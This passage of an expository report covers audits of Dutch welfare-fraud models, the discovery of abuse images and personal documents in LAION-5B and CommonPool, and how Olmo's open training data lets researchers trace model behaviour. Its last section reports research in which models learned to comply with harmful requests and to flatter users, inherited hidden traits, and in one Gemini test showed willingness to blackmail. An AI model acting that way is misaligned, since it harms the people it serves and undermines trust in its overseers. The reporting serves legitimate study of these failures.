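To reduce the bias, the city reweighted the training data. It gave less weight to past cases in which a non-Western applicant had needed investigation, and more to those in which a non-Western applicant had not. It did the reverse for Western applicants. This weakened the link the model had learned between needing investigation and traits common among non-Western applicants. Before reweighting, the model wrongly flagged non-Western applicants at almost twice the rate of Western applicants, and afterwards the rates were nearly equal. But the gap between full-time parents and other applicants, which the city had not checked, grew.

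In mid-2023 the city tried the reweighted model on nearly 1,600 real applications. The model led to more investigations than before and was hardly better than caseworkers at finding faulty applications. Bias also returned in the opposite direction. The model now wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, and women 22% more often than men.

Some of this reversal may have been due to chance. Suppose the pilot had included 800 men and 800 women, and the model had wrongly flagged 15% of the men and 18.3% of the women. The z-score for that gap would be about 1.8, just below the usual significance threshold of 1.96. If both rates were twice as high, the z-score would be about 2.8, and chance would be an unlikely explanation.

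The team wanted to work on the model for about another year. In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, ended the project. He later said he would have found it very hard to justify a biased pilot. The city estimates it spent €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

### Why the bias was hard to remove

Access to the models let the reporters compare groups, but a comparison does not show what to change. Amsterdam's model flagged too many people because more than half of its training cases had needed investigation, whereas caseworkers normally flagged about 7%. Lighthouse Reports thinks a higher cut-off would have solved this, but it found no equally simple explanation for the reversed bias.

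Both cities trained their models on their own staff's judgements. Amsterdam admitted that its labels were open to interpretation, and Rotterdam's labels did not separate honest mistakes from deliberate fraud. If caseworkers had been wrong more often about one group, the model could learn to repeat those errors, and inspecting its weights would not show which past decisions were wrong.

Removing suspect inputs helped only partly, because other inputs carried some of the same information. Rotterdam changed its selection of inputs four times before it stopped using the model. Gemeente Rotterdam's *Data Protection Impact Assessment (DPIA) Rapportage* (2023), the city's privacy review of a planned replacement, proposed training only on randomly selected cases, dropping all free-text fields and testing the remaining inputs for links to origin. The city later abandoned the replacement because it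 could not rule out such links.

Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised Amsterdam, objected to correcting for one trait at a time. A model that is fair to migrants on average may still be unfair to migrant women, or to migrant women in certain postcodes, and bias is harder to detect in smaller groups.

### Privacy, gaming and the cities' replies

Privacy was a serious reason for Rotterdam's refusal, since the records described people's health, relationships and debts. Amsterdam's arrangement shows that outsiders can test a model on such data without receiving it, if the agency cooperates.

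Another objection is that people could game a published model. A dishonest applicant could try out invented details until the score dropped, the reverse of what the reporters did with Sara. How much this matters depends on the inputs. People cannot change their age, and a city can check addresses and past benefits in its own records. Applicants could more easily understate their assets, though investigators already look for that. A city can also keep selecting some people at random, which nobody can avoid by studying the model. The objection is much weaker if only inspectors see the model, in confidence.

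Rotterdam's review would have let people see their own score and the relative importance of each input, which is not enough to calculate a score. There are often other reasons for secrecy. Feathers reports that American agencies regularly refuse requests by claiming trade secrets.

Rotterdam accepted the reporters' overall findings and said its own tests had reached similar conclusions. But in Gemeente Rotterdam's *Privacywaakhond tikt Rotterdam op de vingers* (2023), a letter to the city council, the executive insisted that a re-examination is a periodic interview, not a fraud investigation, and that staff conduct it the same way however the person was chosen. This is a fair point about who decides on benefits, but it does not address the complaint that the model exposed some groups to more of these interviews than others. Ceelie's second case also took more than five months to close.

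### What has changed since

In 2023 Rotterdam was choosing people for re-examination at random. It paused work on the replacement model that year, and by July 2024 its register entry listed development as stopped. The city has not given up on algorithms in general, and in October 2025 *Rotterdams Algoritmekader 2025-2028* (Versteeg, 2025) set out a new framework for using them responsibly.

Amsterdam went back to its caseworkers. The city's own analysis had found that they, too, wrongly flagged some groups more than others, in their case women and Dutch nationals. The city promised a report on human bias in the process, but by June 2025 it had postponed it several times. Harry Bodaar, a welfare policy adviser to the city, said it would not use AI to assess applications again. Smart Check's entry in the Algorithm Register, *Researchworthiness*, last updated in September 2025, lists the model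 as out of use but still says that it treats most groups more equally than the existing process and assesses applications better than staff do.

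## LAION-5B and CommonPool: what outsiders found in open image datasets

Anyone could download LAION-5B and DataComp CommonPool, two enormous image datasets that their makers put on the web. Outsiders could therefore examine them without permission, unlike Rotterdam's training data, which the city refused to release and journalists obtained only because of its mistake. They found links to images of child sexual abuse in LAION-5B, and passports, credit cards and job applications in CommonPool.

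### What the datasets contain

LAION-5B and CommonPool pair images from the web with captions. Most of the captions are alt text, the description a web page provides for people who cannot see an image. An image generator trained on billions of these pairs learns which words go with which kinds of image, and can then produce an image from a written request.

LAION is a non-profit that Christoph Schuhmann, a German high school teacher, founded in 2021. *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (2026) describes how LAION's researchers took image links and alt text from Common Crawl, a non-profit archive of public web pages. They used software to discard pairs in which the text did not match the picture. LAION-5B had about 5.85 billion entries, each with a link, a caption and a few extra details, such as a score for how likely the picture was to be unsafe. It contained no images, partly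 because of copyright. To train a model on it, people had to use a program to download the pictures from their original websites.

According to *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (Hong, Hutson and colleagues, 2025), the developers of the image generators Stable Diffusion and Midjourney have disclosed that they trained on parts of LAION-5B. CommonPool, which another group released in April 2023, was meant as a follow-up. It has 12.8 billion entries, draws on the same archive as LAION-5B and overlaps substantially with it. Both datasets are too large for anyone to look through by eye, since viewing CommonPool at one picture a second would take about 400 years.

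### Searching for known abuse images

David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory, a research group that studied online harms, began searching LAION-5B in September 2023, after an outside party reported finding worrying material in it and could not get anyone to act. People had raised such suspicions before, but checking them was legally risky because ordinary researchers are not allowed to search for images of child abuse.

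Thiel avoided this problem by using digital fingerprints, also called hashes, which are short codes computed from an image. Child protection organisations keep lists of the fingerprints of abuse images they have already identified, so a computer can recognise a known image without anyone looking at it. Of the two main types, cryptographic fingerprints find only exact copies, because any change to the file completely changes the fingerprint. Perceptual fingerprints are based on what the picture looks like and can still match after someone has resized it.

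Thiel (2023), in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, combined several methods (CSAM stands for child sexual abuse material). He explained them in an interview with Hendrix (2023), *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data*:

1. He took the entries that LAION's own software had scored as most likely to be unsafe and sent their links to PhotoDNA, a Microsoft service that fetches each picture and compares its perceptual fingerprint with those of known abuse images.
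2. He passed the matches to the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, whose staff are allowed to view such images and could remove any mistakes.
3. He looked for other entries that resembled the confirmed ones, using numerical descriptions of the pictures, and sent these to PhotoDNA too.
4. To find abuse images that were not yet on any list, he used detection software from Thorn, a child safety organisation, and again sent the likeliest cases to Canada.
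5. He compared cryptographic fingerprints stored with the dataset against a list from the American National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC).

Checking all of LAION-5B would have taken 37 years at PhotoDNA's default rate of about five links a second. The team examined more than 32 million entries, or about 0.5% of the dataset, according to The Register's *Study uncovers presence of CSAM in popular AI training dataset* (2023).

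### What the two totals mean

The search produced 3,226 suspected instances, of which outside experts validated 1,008, according to 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse*. Some images appeared more than once, so the 1,008 validated entries represent fewer distinct images. The other 2,218 entries were not necessarily harmless. For example, an image that is no longer online can still match a stored fingerprint, but nobody can open the link to confirm what it showed.

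Even the larger number is probably too low. About 30% of the links Thiel checked were dead, and he expected abuse images to disappear faster than other images. Someone who downloaded the dataset a year earlier could have received images that Thiel could no longer find. His "gut feeling" was that the true total was two to five times what he had found.

The search showed less about the image generators. Thiel judged in the report that the abuse images probably had some influence on models trained on them, but noted that a model can also combine what it has separately learned about children and about sexual activity. Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion, told The Register that it had trained its models on a filtered subset of LAION-5B, but did not say whether that subset contained any of the images. The Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models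 Trained on Child Abuse* stated more definitely that such models "are trained directly" on the material. That is very likely true of models trained on a broad part of the dataset, but Thiel had searched the published list of links, not any company's own copy.

### Withdrawal and reissue

LAION withdrew the dataset on 19 December 2023, the day before Stanford published the report. In *Releasing Re-LAION-5B*, LAION (2024) complained that it had heard of the findings from a journalist, although Stanford had known for weeks or months. The complaint is reasonable, because security researchers normally warn an organisation first so that it can fix a fault before the public hears of it, and the links stayed available in the meantime.

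LAION had filtered the data before releasing it, using keywords and its own image-recognition software. Thiel thought LAION could have removed essentially every known abuse image by working with a child protection organisation from the start. For the reissue, LAION obtained 16.2 million fingerprints from the Canadian centre and Britain's Internet Watch Foundation, as well as Thiel's own list. It had already computed fingerprints for the whole dataset in early 2023 for another purpose, so it could compare the lists with these without opening any links.

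The Canadian list matched 1,129 entries, the British list 18, and Thiel's list 1,714. Some entries were on more than one list, so the total was 2,236 distinct entries, including the 1,008 that Stanford had validated. LAION removed them all and released the cleaned dataset, Re-LAION-5B, in August 2024.

LAION calls 2,236 a strict upper bound, because many of the links were probably dead, and says the figure refutes claims that there were many thousands. This overstates the result, because the figure is an upper limit only for working links to images that were on those lists by July 2024. LAION matched exact fingerprints, so it could have missed resized copies of known images and any image that no organisation had yet identified.

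Removing the links safely was also difficult. Public datasets usually come with a record of changes, and Thiel realised that if LAION removed only the illegal links, anyone could compare the new version with the old one and get a list of links to abuse images. LAION therefore removed tens of millions of other entries at the same time, most of them because its software had scored them as likely to be explicit. People with old copies can delete everything missing from the new version without learning which links were illegal.

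None of this changed the models that people had already trained. Thiel told Hendrix that most of the harm came from those models, and that there were probably thousands based on Stable Diffusion 1.5, an early version popular for making explicit images.

### What a random sample can show

Hong and colleagues wanted to estimate how much personal information CommonPool held, so they needed a random sample. In April 2025 they downloaded the smallest official version, which has 12.8 million entries picked at random from the full 12.8 billion. This is 0.1% of the dataset, so each item they found represents about 1,000 in the whole.

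Suppose an auditor searches such a sample for some kind of document and finds none. If the full dataset holds N of them, each had a 99.9% chance of being left out of the sample, so the chance that the sample missed them all is about

0.999^N.

For N = 1,000 this is 37%, and for N = 3,000 it is 5%. The auditor can therefore say with 95% confidence only that the full dataset holds fewer than about 3,000. Even this assumes that the auditor would have recognised every one in the sample.

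A random sample is therefore a poor way to look for something rare. A random sample of 12.8 million entries from LAION-5B would have contained about two of the 1,008 validated abuse images on average, and about one in nine such samples would have contained none. Thiel found the images by searching where they were most likely to be.

The count from a targeted search can't be scaled up to the whole dataset. Thiel's 32 million entries were about one in 183 of those in LAION-5B, but multiplying his count of 1,008 by 183 would give a meaningless total of about 184,000, because he had deliberately chosen the most suspicious entries. Hong and colleagues could scale up their counts because their sample was representative.

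### Documents and faces in CommonPool

To find documents, Hong and colleagues ran software that reads the text inside pictures. They searched this text and the captions for keywords, and used Presidio, a Microsoft tool that flags names, identity numbers and other personal details. Presidio often wrongly flagged random strings of digits as identity numbers, so the researchers checked the flagged pictures by eye before counting any.

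Researchers who examined part of CommonPool found credit cards with their security codes, driver's licences, passports, US social security numbers and birth certificates. They did not estimate how many identity documents the full dataset holds. One social security number appeared in a military document that had been posted from a social media account in the name of the person the number belonged to. The copy in CommonPool came from a different website, so deleting the original post would not have kept the document out of the dataset.

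The researchers counted job applications more carefully. They searched for words such as "resume" and "cover letter" and found 3,634 pictures they could download. After removing illegible documents, obvious fakes and pictures of other things, they had 805. They then looked for each applicant online and counted a document only if a LinkedIn profile or similar source matched it on at least three details, such as a job title, a city and a graduation year, which left 168. Some of these gave the applicant's race, disability or criminal record, or their children's birth dates.

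Multiplying 168 by 1,000 gives an estimate of 168,000 for the full dataset. The usual margin of error for a count is about twice its square root, which is 26 here. Multiplied by 1,000, that would give a range of roughly 142,000 to 194,000. Hong and colleagues use a wider range because they made several estimates at once, which raises the chance that at least one is wrong.

| | Entries searched | Found | Estimate for all of CommonPool |
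|---|---|---|---|
| Job applications matched to a real person | 12.8 million | 168 | 136,000 to 200,000 |
| Pictures from sites in US children's privacy schemes | 12.8 million | 315 | 272,000 to 358,000 |
| Pictures with a human face and no blurring | 100,000 | 854 | 100 million to 119 million |

The true number of job applications is probably higher, because these ranges account for random sampling error but not for applications the search missed. In a trial on 100 pictures, the text-reading software recognised only 68% of the words. More than a fifth of the image links no longer worked, and the researchers could not confirm applicants who had no public profile.

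The last row of the table covers a test of face blurring, CommonPool's main privacy protection. CommonPool's makers had run a face detector over the pictures, and the program that downloads the dataset blurs every face the detector found. Hong and colleagues ran a second detector, Amazon's Rekognition, on 100,000 random pictures. It reported faces in 1,445 pictures where the first detector had reported none. The researchers checked those pictures by eye and found real human faces in 854, drawings in 357 and no face at all in 234.

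The blurring worked fairly well for a tool of its kind. The 854 pictures with missed faces amount to less than 5% of the roughly 19,000 in which Rekognition reported faces. But at the scale of CommonPool, this means at least 100 million pictures with missed faces. Most of the missed faces covered less than 400 square pixels and would be hard to recognise, though others were clear. Of the 854 pictures, 52 came with a name.

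Blurring faces also doesn't remove names from captions, and users can turn the blurring off. The dataset lists the position of every face the detector found, which would help anyone who wanted to extract the faces.

### When information online counts as public

Developers who collect data from the web often argue that it was already public. California and Oregon exempt "publicly available" information from their privacy laws, but Hong and colleagues argue that the exemption does not cover everything online. For material that people post about themselves, the exemption in both states depends on whether a company has reasonable grounds to believe that the person lawfully made it public. A program that collects billions of pictures cannot determine whether the person in a picture posted it, a hacker leaked it or a friend shared it with a small group.

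One picture in the sample shows a couple at an event for queer students, and the caption names one of them, who was in high school. The student had given the photo to a news site for an article. Hong and colleagues think the student probably agreed to appear in that article, but not to have the photo used as training data.

The European Union's data protection law, the GDPR, has no general exemption for public information. To use personal data, anyone the law covers needs a legal ground, such as consent or a "legitimate interest" that outweighs the interests of the people concerned. Hong and colleagues doubt that a developer using CommonPool could meet this test, because many of the pictures went online before image generators existed, when nobody could have expected this use.

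Hong and colleagues argue persuasively that leaked documents and pictures of children do not qualify as publicly available, but they overstate their case when they conclude that CommonPool as a whole does not qualify. They accept elsewhere that news coverage and people's own open posts may be exempt, so whether the exemption applies depends on the picture. But a company cannot check 12.8 billion pictures one by one. They want state legislatures to exclude scraped data from the exemption unless the company can show that the person meant to allow unrestricted reuse.

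California's law applies to for-profit businesses, so it probably does not bind the academics who compiled CommonPool, but it could bind a large company that trains a model on the dataset. CommonPool's makers say they intended it for research, but its licence allows commercial use.

### Open, restricted or closed

LAION argues that open data is the safest kind because anyone can inspect it and report problems. Open data also lets scientists repeat each other's experiments, which they cannot do with a model whose training data is secret. Hong and colleagues add that many developers train on the same dataset, so a single audit can reveal a problem that affects all their models.

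The two audits support this argument. The person who first raised the alarm about LAION-5B, the Stanford team and the academics who studied CommonPool all started without asking the datasets' makers for access. But LAION-5B had been in use for more than a year before Thiel's report, so openness did not guarantee that problems would be found quickly.

Publishing a dataset also spreads the material in it. CommonPool and its smaller versions had been downloaded 2.2 million times by the time of the audit. Each download fetches the pictures again, and captions remain in the dataset even when the pictures are gone. In 2022 an artist found photographs from her medical treatment in LAION-5B. A member of LAION replied that the website hosting the pictures was responsible, since LAION did not host any images. That is technically correct, but it does little to help someone whose records anyone can find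 through the dataset.

Researchers can spread illegal images without knowing it. In 2025 the Canadian Centre for Child Protection examined NudeNet, a collection of more than 700,000 images used to build software that detects nudity. According to 404 Media's *AI Dataset for Detecting Nudity Contained Child Sexual Abuse Images*, the Centre found more than 120 images of identified or known victims, and more than 250 academic works had used or cited the collection.

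Auditors face a smaller version of the same problem, because they must handle the material to report on it. Hong and colleagues kept the images on a secure server and disguised the examples they published, changing some details so that readers could not search for the originals. Their university's ethics board did not count the audit as human-subjects research, because the data came from the web. The researchers think boards should reconsider that rule.

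These risks are the case for limiting such data to vetted researchers. LAION has gone some way towards this by requiring people who want Re-LAION-5B to state their affiliation and agree to use it for research. This is a light check, and it does nothing about the copies already in circulation. Stricter vetting would protect people better, but it could exclude whoever first noticed the problem in LAION-5B. It would also let dataset owners choose who inspects their data.

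Inspectors do not always need a copy of the data. Amsterdam's officials ran journalists' tests on records the journalists never received, and LAION matched 16.2 million fingerprints without opening a picture. A child protection organisation could check a private dataset in the same way. But fingerprint matching finds only known images, so it would not have uncovered the job applications or the failures of the blurring tool.

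Keeping a dataset closed avoids the harm of publishing it, but closed datasets can contain the same material, since many companies also collect data from the public web. In January 2026, Bloomberg Government's *Amazon Discovered Child Sex Abuse Content in AI Training Data* reported that Amazon had flagged hundreds of thousands of suspected abuse images and videos the previous year. Amazon removed them before training its models, but child safety officials said the company had not told them where the material came from.

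Amazon (2026) told Senator Charles Grassley in an April letter that it had reported 1,098,047 items to NCMEC. Its staff had since reviewed them and confirmed 4,376, while the other 99.6% were false alarms. Amazon withdrew the mistaken reports and gave NCMEC the web addresses of the confirmed items where it had them.

Amazon deserves credit for searching its data and publishing the result, but outsiders could not have discovered the error and cannot check the corrected figure. A company that publishes less also avoids the kind of criticism LAION received. Thiel told Hendrix that newer versions of Stable Diffusion were safer in some ways but came with less information about their training. He wants closed datasets to be open to public audit too.

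## Olmo and Apertus: language models published with their training data

Most companies that build large language models do not publish the training data. Olmo and Apertus come with their training data and code, so outsiders can search the data and train the models again with some of it left out.

### What the two projects release

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit in Seattle, develops Olmo. Its largest current Olmo models, Olmo 3 and the improved Olmo 3.1, date from November and December 2025 and have up to 32 billion weights. Ai2 added Olmo Hybrid, which has a different architecture, in March 2026. It announced the newest models in *Introducing Olmicro* on 30 November 2026. These five models have 275 million to 2.7 billion weights and are meant for researchers with modest hardware.

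*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes how the model was trained in stages. The first, pretraining, used up to 5.9 trillion tokens (a token is a word or part of one) from web pages, scientific papers and computer code. Midtraining added 100 billion tokens with more mathematics, programming and question answering, and a third stage trained the model to handle long documents. The last rounds turned it into an assistant by training it on sample answers (supervised fine-tuning), on pairs of better and worse answers (preference training), and then on problems with rewards for good answers (reinforcement learning).

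Ai2 publishes the data, code and logs for every stage of training. It also publishes checkpoints, copies of the model saved during training, so researchers can see at which stage a behavior appeared. Olmicro comes with 1,707 checkpoints.

Apertus is a Swiss public project led by the universities ETH Zurich and EPFL. CSCS (2026), the national supercomputing centre where the team trained the model, announced version 1.5 in July 2026. This version handles images and sound as well as text, and its licence allows commercial use. According to Public AI's *With 1.5x the love, from Switzerland*, the team built it by further training the September 2025 version, on 4 trillion more tokens for the model with 8 billion weights and 2 trillion more for the one with 70 billion. The weights, data and training details are again open. The canton of Ticino uses Apertus to translate sensitive government documents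 without sending them to a commercial provider.

Many more developers publish only the weights. Anyone can run, examine and fine-tune such an "open-weight" model, which amounts to white-box access. But the weights contain no readable record of what the model was trained on. An outsider can measure how well Qwen 3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, does on a mathematics test, but cannot look up whether the test was in its training data.

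### Whether open source AI requires open data

Meta and other companies have called their open-weight models "open source", a term from software. Open-source software comes with its source code, the text that programmers write and edit. People disagree about what the equivalent is for an AI model.

In October 2024, the Open Source Initiative, the non-profit that maintains the standard definition of open source software, published a definition of open source AI. Developers must release the weights, the code, and information about the data detailed enough for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. They must describe all the data and say where to get whatever is available, but they do not have to release the data itself.

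The main argument for this compromise is that some useful data cannot be public. A hospital might train a model on patient records and publish everything else, and a stricter definition would exclude that model. Copyright can also prevent publication, and the rules differ between countries. Critics such as the Software Freedom Conservancy, a charity that supports free software, replied that the definition erodes the meaning of "open source" because people cannot fully study or rebuild a model without its data. Meta, whose Llama models did not qualify, also rejected the definition.

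The Decoder's *OLMo 2 32B sets a new standard for true open source LLMs* treats public training data as essential and contrasts Olmo with Llama on that basis. *Project Greenhouse* (2026) applies a stricter standard. Ai2 released the weights, data and code for its research assistant DR Tulu, but *Project Greenhouse* does not count it as fully open because Ai2 built it on an open-weight model whose pretraining data is not fully available. The OSAI Index assesses openness on separate criteria, including whether open-source licences cover all the data sources.

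For inspection, the critics have the better case, because nobody can search a description of the data for a particular sentence or train a model on it. The hospital may have good reasons to withhold its records, but doing so still limits what outsiders can check.

### How OLMoTrace finds a match

*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that shows which phrases in an Olmo model's answer occur word for word in the training data. For the largest OLMo 2 model, the tool searches 3.2 billion documents containing 4.6 trillion tokens.

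The tool relies on an index prepared in advance. For every position in the training data, the index lists the text that starts there, and the list is in alphabetical order. If the training data were only "the cat sat on the mat", the list would be:

- cat sat on the mat
- mat
- on the mat
- sat on the mat
- the cat sat on the mat
- the mat

Suppose the model writes "the cat sat on a chair". That phrase is not in the list, but it would come alphabetically just before "the cat sat on the mat", which shares its first four words. The longest match is always with one of the two entries next to that position, so a single search finds it.

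The search itself is quick. The program looks at the middle of the list, discards the half that cannot contain the phrase, and repeats. Forty such halvings are enough for a trillion entries, since 2^40 is about 1.1 trillion. OLMoTrace then works through five steps:

1. It searches from every token in the answer and keeps the longest match from each, dropping any match that lies inside a longer one. A match cannot run past the end of a sentence.
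2. It multiplies together the frequencies of the tokens in each match. Long phrases and rare words give a low result, and the tool keeps the lowest ones, about one for every 20 tokens in the answer.
3. It retrieves up to ten documents containing each phrase, picking ten at random if there are more.
4. It merges overlapping phrases, and excerpts that come from the same document.
5. It ranks the documents by how many distinctive words they share with the question and the answer.

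Liu and colleagues timed the first three steps, which involve most of the computation, on 98 conversations with answers averaging 458 tokens. The search took an average of 4.46 seconds on a rented computer without graphics chips. They also used OpenAI's GPT-4o to grade the top-ranked documents, and it rated 63% of them relevant.

Any company could run the same search on its own secret data and show inspectors only the matches. The matches would still reveal some of that data, and Liu and colleagues warn that the search tool can make copyrighted text and personal information in the data easier to find.

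### Looking for test questions in the training data

Developers advertise their models with scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. If the questions were in the training data, a model may score well by repeating answers from that data. Researchers call this overlap contamination, and anyone can check for it when the training data is open.

Suppose a benchmark has 500 questions and a model answers 330 correctly, or 66%. An inspector searches the training data for long word sequences from each question and finds 100 of the questions there. The inspector then scores those 100 separately, both for this model and for a second model whose published training data contains none of the 500 questions.

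| | 100 questions found in the first model's data | 400 questions not found | All 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 90 (90%) | 240 (60%) | 330 (66%) |
| Second model | 65 (65%) | 240 (60%) | 305 (61%) |

The first model scored 30 percentage points higher on the 100 questions it had seen than on those it had not. The second model, which had seen none of those 100, also scored 5 points higher on them, which suggests that they are slightly easier. Memory could explain the remaining 25 points or so. These numbers are invented. The inspector would need the training data to produce either row of the table.

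This problem affects research on open-weight models. Ettinger and colleagues point to experiments in which reinforcement learning with meaningless rewards raised test scores as much as rewards for correct answers. Contamination could explain this, because almost any further training might bring out answers the model has already memorized. For their own experiments, they removed practice problems that overlapped with the earlier training data and published the tool they use to remove test questions.

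A search for exact wording can produce false alarms. An Olmo model correctly solved a problem from the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, and OLMoTrace found a line of the model's working in the training data. The line calculates the number of ways to choose four things from ten, which is 210. That calculation comes up in many unrelated problems, so the match does not show that the competition problem was in the training data.

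An exact search also misses questions that someone has reworded. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) describes a test in which researchers renamed the variables in code snippets and used OLMoTrace to search for the originals. OLMoTrace could handle very short snippets, but it did much worse than a rival method on longer ones, because each changed name broke the match into fragments that many other documents also contained.

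### Why a match is not a cause

Liu and colleagues warn that users should not treat a matching document as the cause of an answer. The model might have written the same sentence without that document, having learned the fact from many others. The answer might also depend mainly on documents that share none of its wording.

A better test is to train the model again without the suspected examples and see whether its behaviour changes. Removing any large amount of data can change a model, so the comparison should be with a third version that lost the same number of examples at random:

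effect = rate of the behaviour after random removal − rate after targeted removal.

The same data can also produce models that behave differently, so one run of each may not be enough.

Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, by Frank Xiao and Santiago Aranguri (2026), reports an experiment of this kind on the 7-billion-weight OLMo 2. After preference training, the model began to comply with some harmful requests it used to refuse. This happened when the request included a formatting instruction, such as a 50-word limit on a request to spread false information about a competitor. Xiao and Aranguri could trace this change to preference training because Ai2 had published the checkpoints from just before and just after it.

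To find the training examples behind the change, they first measured how the model's internal activity differed between complying and refusing, averaged over 150 harmful requests. They then ranked the 378,000 training examples, each of which contained a preferred and a rejected answer, by how closely the difference between the two answers resembled the difference between complying and refusing. Many of the top-ranked examples looked mislabelled. In one, the preferred answer was a poem mocking a public figure's appearance and the rejected answer was a refusal to write it.

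Xiao and Aranguri removed the top 30,000 examples, about 8% of the total, and repeated the preference training from the earlier checkpoint. The rate of harmful answers on 120 test requests fell by 63%, with no drop in scores on tests of mathematics or following instructions. Swapping the preferred and rejected labels on the same examples, instead of removing them, cut the rate by 78% but slightly lowered mathematics scores. Twenty other AI models had written the answers in the data, and leaving out answers from the four worst models cut the rate by 84%.

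This is good evidence that the examples caused much of the behaviour. The experiment required the data, the code, a checkpoint and the weights, so an outsider with only the finished model could not have done it.

Pretraining data is much larger, so a less direct method suits it. Ai2's *How a Georgia Tech team used the open Olmo stack* describes how Glenn Matlin and Chandreyi Chakraborty sampled 5.68 million of the 1.26 billion documents behind Olmo 3 and estimated mathematically how much each had influenced the model's answers. Fiction and other writing rich in dialogue had an unusually large influence on answers to questions about people's feelings and intentions. When they made the model "unlearn" the most influential literary documents, its score on those questions fell further than when it unlearned random documents from the same category. This is weaker evidence than retraining the model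 without the documents would give, because unlearning alters a model that has already been trained on them.

### When removing the data changes nothing

Other behaviours have been much harder to trace to particular examples. Rosser and Lee, in *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, tried to remove seven behaviours from a version of the 7-billion-weight Olmo 3, including its use of bold type, its leaning towards liberal answers and its tendency to tell upset users that their feelings are valid. They scored 25,000 fine-tuning examples with several methods, removed the 10% or 25% that seemed most responsible for each behaviour, and retrained the model.

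For most of the habits, this worked no better than removing examples at random. Only about 0.2% of the examples contained a phrase like "your feelings are valid", yet removing the 10% most closely linked to that habit did not make the model use such phrases less often. Deleting the bold formatting from every example did not reduce the model's use of bold either.

The methods did work when Rosser and Lee knew where the problem was. They mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice, which can make a model behave badly in general, with 6,000 harmless conversations. A model trained on the mixture gave harmful answers 18.7% of the time. An AI judge picked 6,000 examples to remove, of which 5,837 were risky financial advice. After retraining without them, the rate was zero, compared with 13.9% after random removal.

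Rosser and Lee think the model had already picked up most of the habits during midtraining, which includes many examples of assistants answering questions. They think fine-tuning then mainly taught it to act like an assistant, which brought out those habits. A model fine-tuned only on programming problems supports this, as it also showed the liberal leaning and the habit of presenting both sides. However, they approximated Ai2's fine-tuning with 1% of the data and trained only a small set of added weights, so the full process might give different results.

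They could reliably remove only one habit, refusing harmful requests. This fits with Goodfire's result, which also concerned refusals. Retraining can therefore show that particular examples matter. If a habit persists after retraining, its cause may still be in the data, either at an earlier training stage or spread over so many examples that removing a tenth of them makes no difference.

### What reading the data can miss

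Training can also change a model in ways that are hard to predict from the training examples. *How Language Models Learn Taste* (2026) studies how models come to favour certain products. When asked to choose a sauce, the 7-billion-weight Olmo 3 picked pesto 5% of the time after pretraining, 27% after fine-tuning and 67% after preference training, while ketchup fell from 72% to 6%. The researchers searched 260,000 preference pairs for requests to recommend products in 26 categories. Only three pairs had a preferred answer that named the brand the model came to favour, and one had a rejected answer that named it.

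So the data contained almost nothing that openly taught these tastes. They may have come from the AI models that helped make the data, since a model judged half of Olmo 3's preference pairs. Preference training on a related dataset judged only by GPT-4o moved the model's brand choices about 8 percentage points towards GPT-4o's own (plausible range 2 to 14).

The main finding of *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) is that a tendency to agree with users can pass to a model through neutral data. The paper also counts how often the answers in Olmo 3's preference data agree with the user. On a scale from 0 to 1, the preferred answers average 0.501 and the rejected ones 0.511. Where the user was wrong and only one of the two answers agreed, the agreeing answer was preferred in just 11% of pairs. From these figures alone, a reader would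 conclude that the data discourages flattery, if it has any effect at all.

The best-known demonstration is *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud et al., 2025). The researchers gave a "teacher" model a trait, such as a fondness for owls, and had it write sequences of numbers. A "student" model trained on those numbers became fond of owls too, even after the researchers had filtered out anything that referred to the trait. They saw this only when teacher and student started from the same base model, which limits how far the result applies, but developers often train new models on text written by their older ones.

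In *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, Engels and Nanda (2026) similarly traced two traits in Google's Gemini largely to the model that had written the answers used to fine-tune it. The traits were confusion about the date and a willingness to blackmail in a contrived test. With some small sets of prompts, deleting the examples did not remove the trait, but having a different model write the answers did.

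Anthropic researchers showed in October 2026 that harmful training data can also pass safety screening.

The published data is therefore less complete than it looks. An inspector can read every answer that other models contributed to Olmo's training, but usually not the data those models were trained on.

Combining the data with the model's internal activity works better than reading the data alone. In *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?*, Sun, Conmy and Engels used both to predict how preference training would change the values Olmo 3 expresses, without doing the training. Their predictions had a rank correlation of 0.74 with the actual changes, where 1 would mean exactly the right order.

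Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging* applies the same idea to behaviour in general. According to Ai2, it showed that preference training had made Olmo 3 more willing to write fan fiction in which characters relaxing in a pond pass gas and kill the fish. The behaviour is harmless, but an auditor with only black-box access would be unlikely to think of testing for it.

### Cost and the gap in ability

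Goodfire's retraining was affordable because it repeated only one late stage. Producing the 32-billion-weight Olmo 3 took about 56 days on 1,024 specialised chips, or $2.75 million at $2 per chip per hour. Training it from scratch ten times, once for each of ten suspected groups of documents, would cost more than $27 million, even without repeat runs to allow for chance.

Experimenting on small models takes much less compute. Pretraining the smallest Olmicro takes about a day on eight chips, and the largest about a week on 128. A university could repeat the smaller run many times, but it would then have to ask whether the result holds for a model a hundred times the size.

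Fully open models are also less capable than the leading closed ones. Olmo 3.1 does well against open-weight models of its size. It scored 78.1% on the 2025 AIME math problems, ahead of Qwen 3's 70.9%, but on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, it scored 57.5% to Qwen 3's 67.3%. Ettinger and colleagues did not compare it with the leading closed models, which are well ahead of any open model this small.

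The larger model in Apertus's first release scored 0.1% on the same AIME problems. Version 1.5 reasons better, but Ibrahim (2026) reported in *Has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* that weaknesses on key tasks still made it hard for Apertus to compete, even after four million downloads. Imanol Schlag, one of the project's leaders, told CSCS that Apertus was not meant to compete with private companies' most advanced models.

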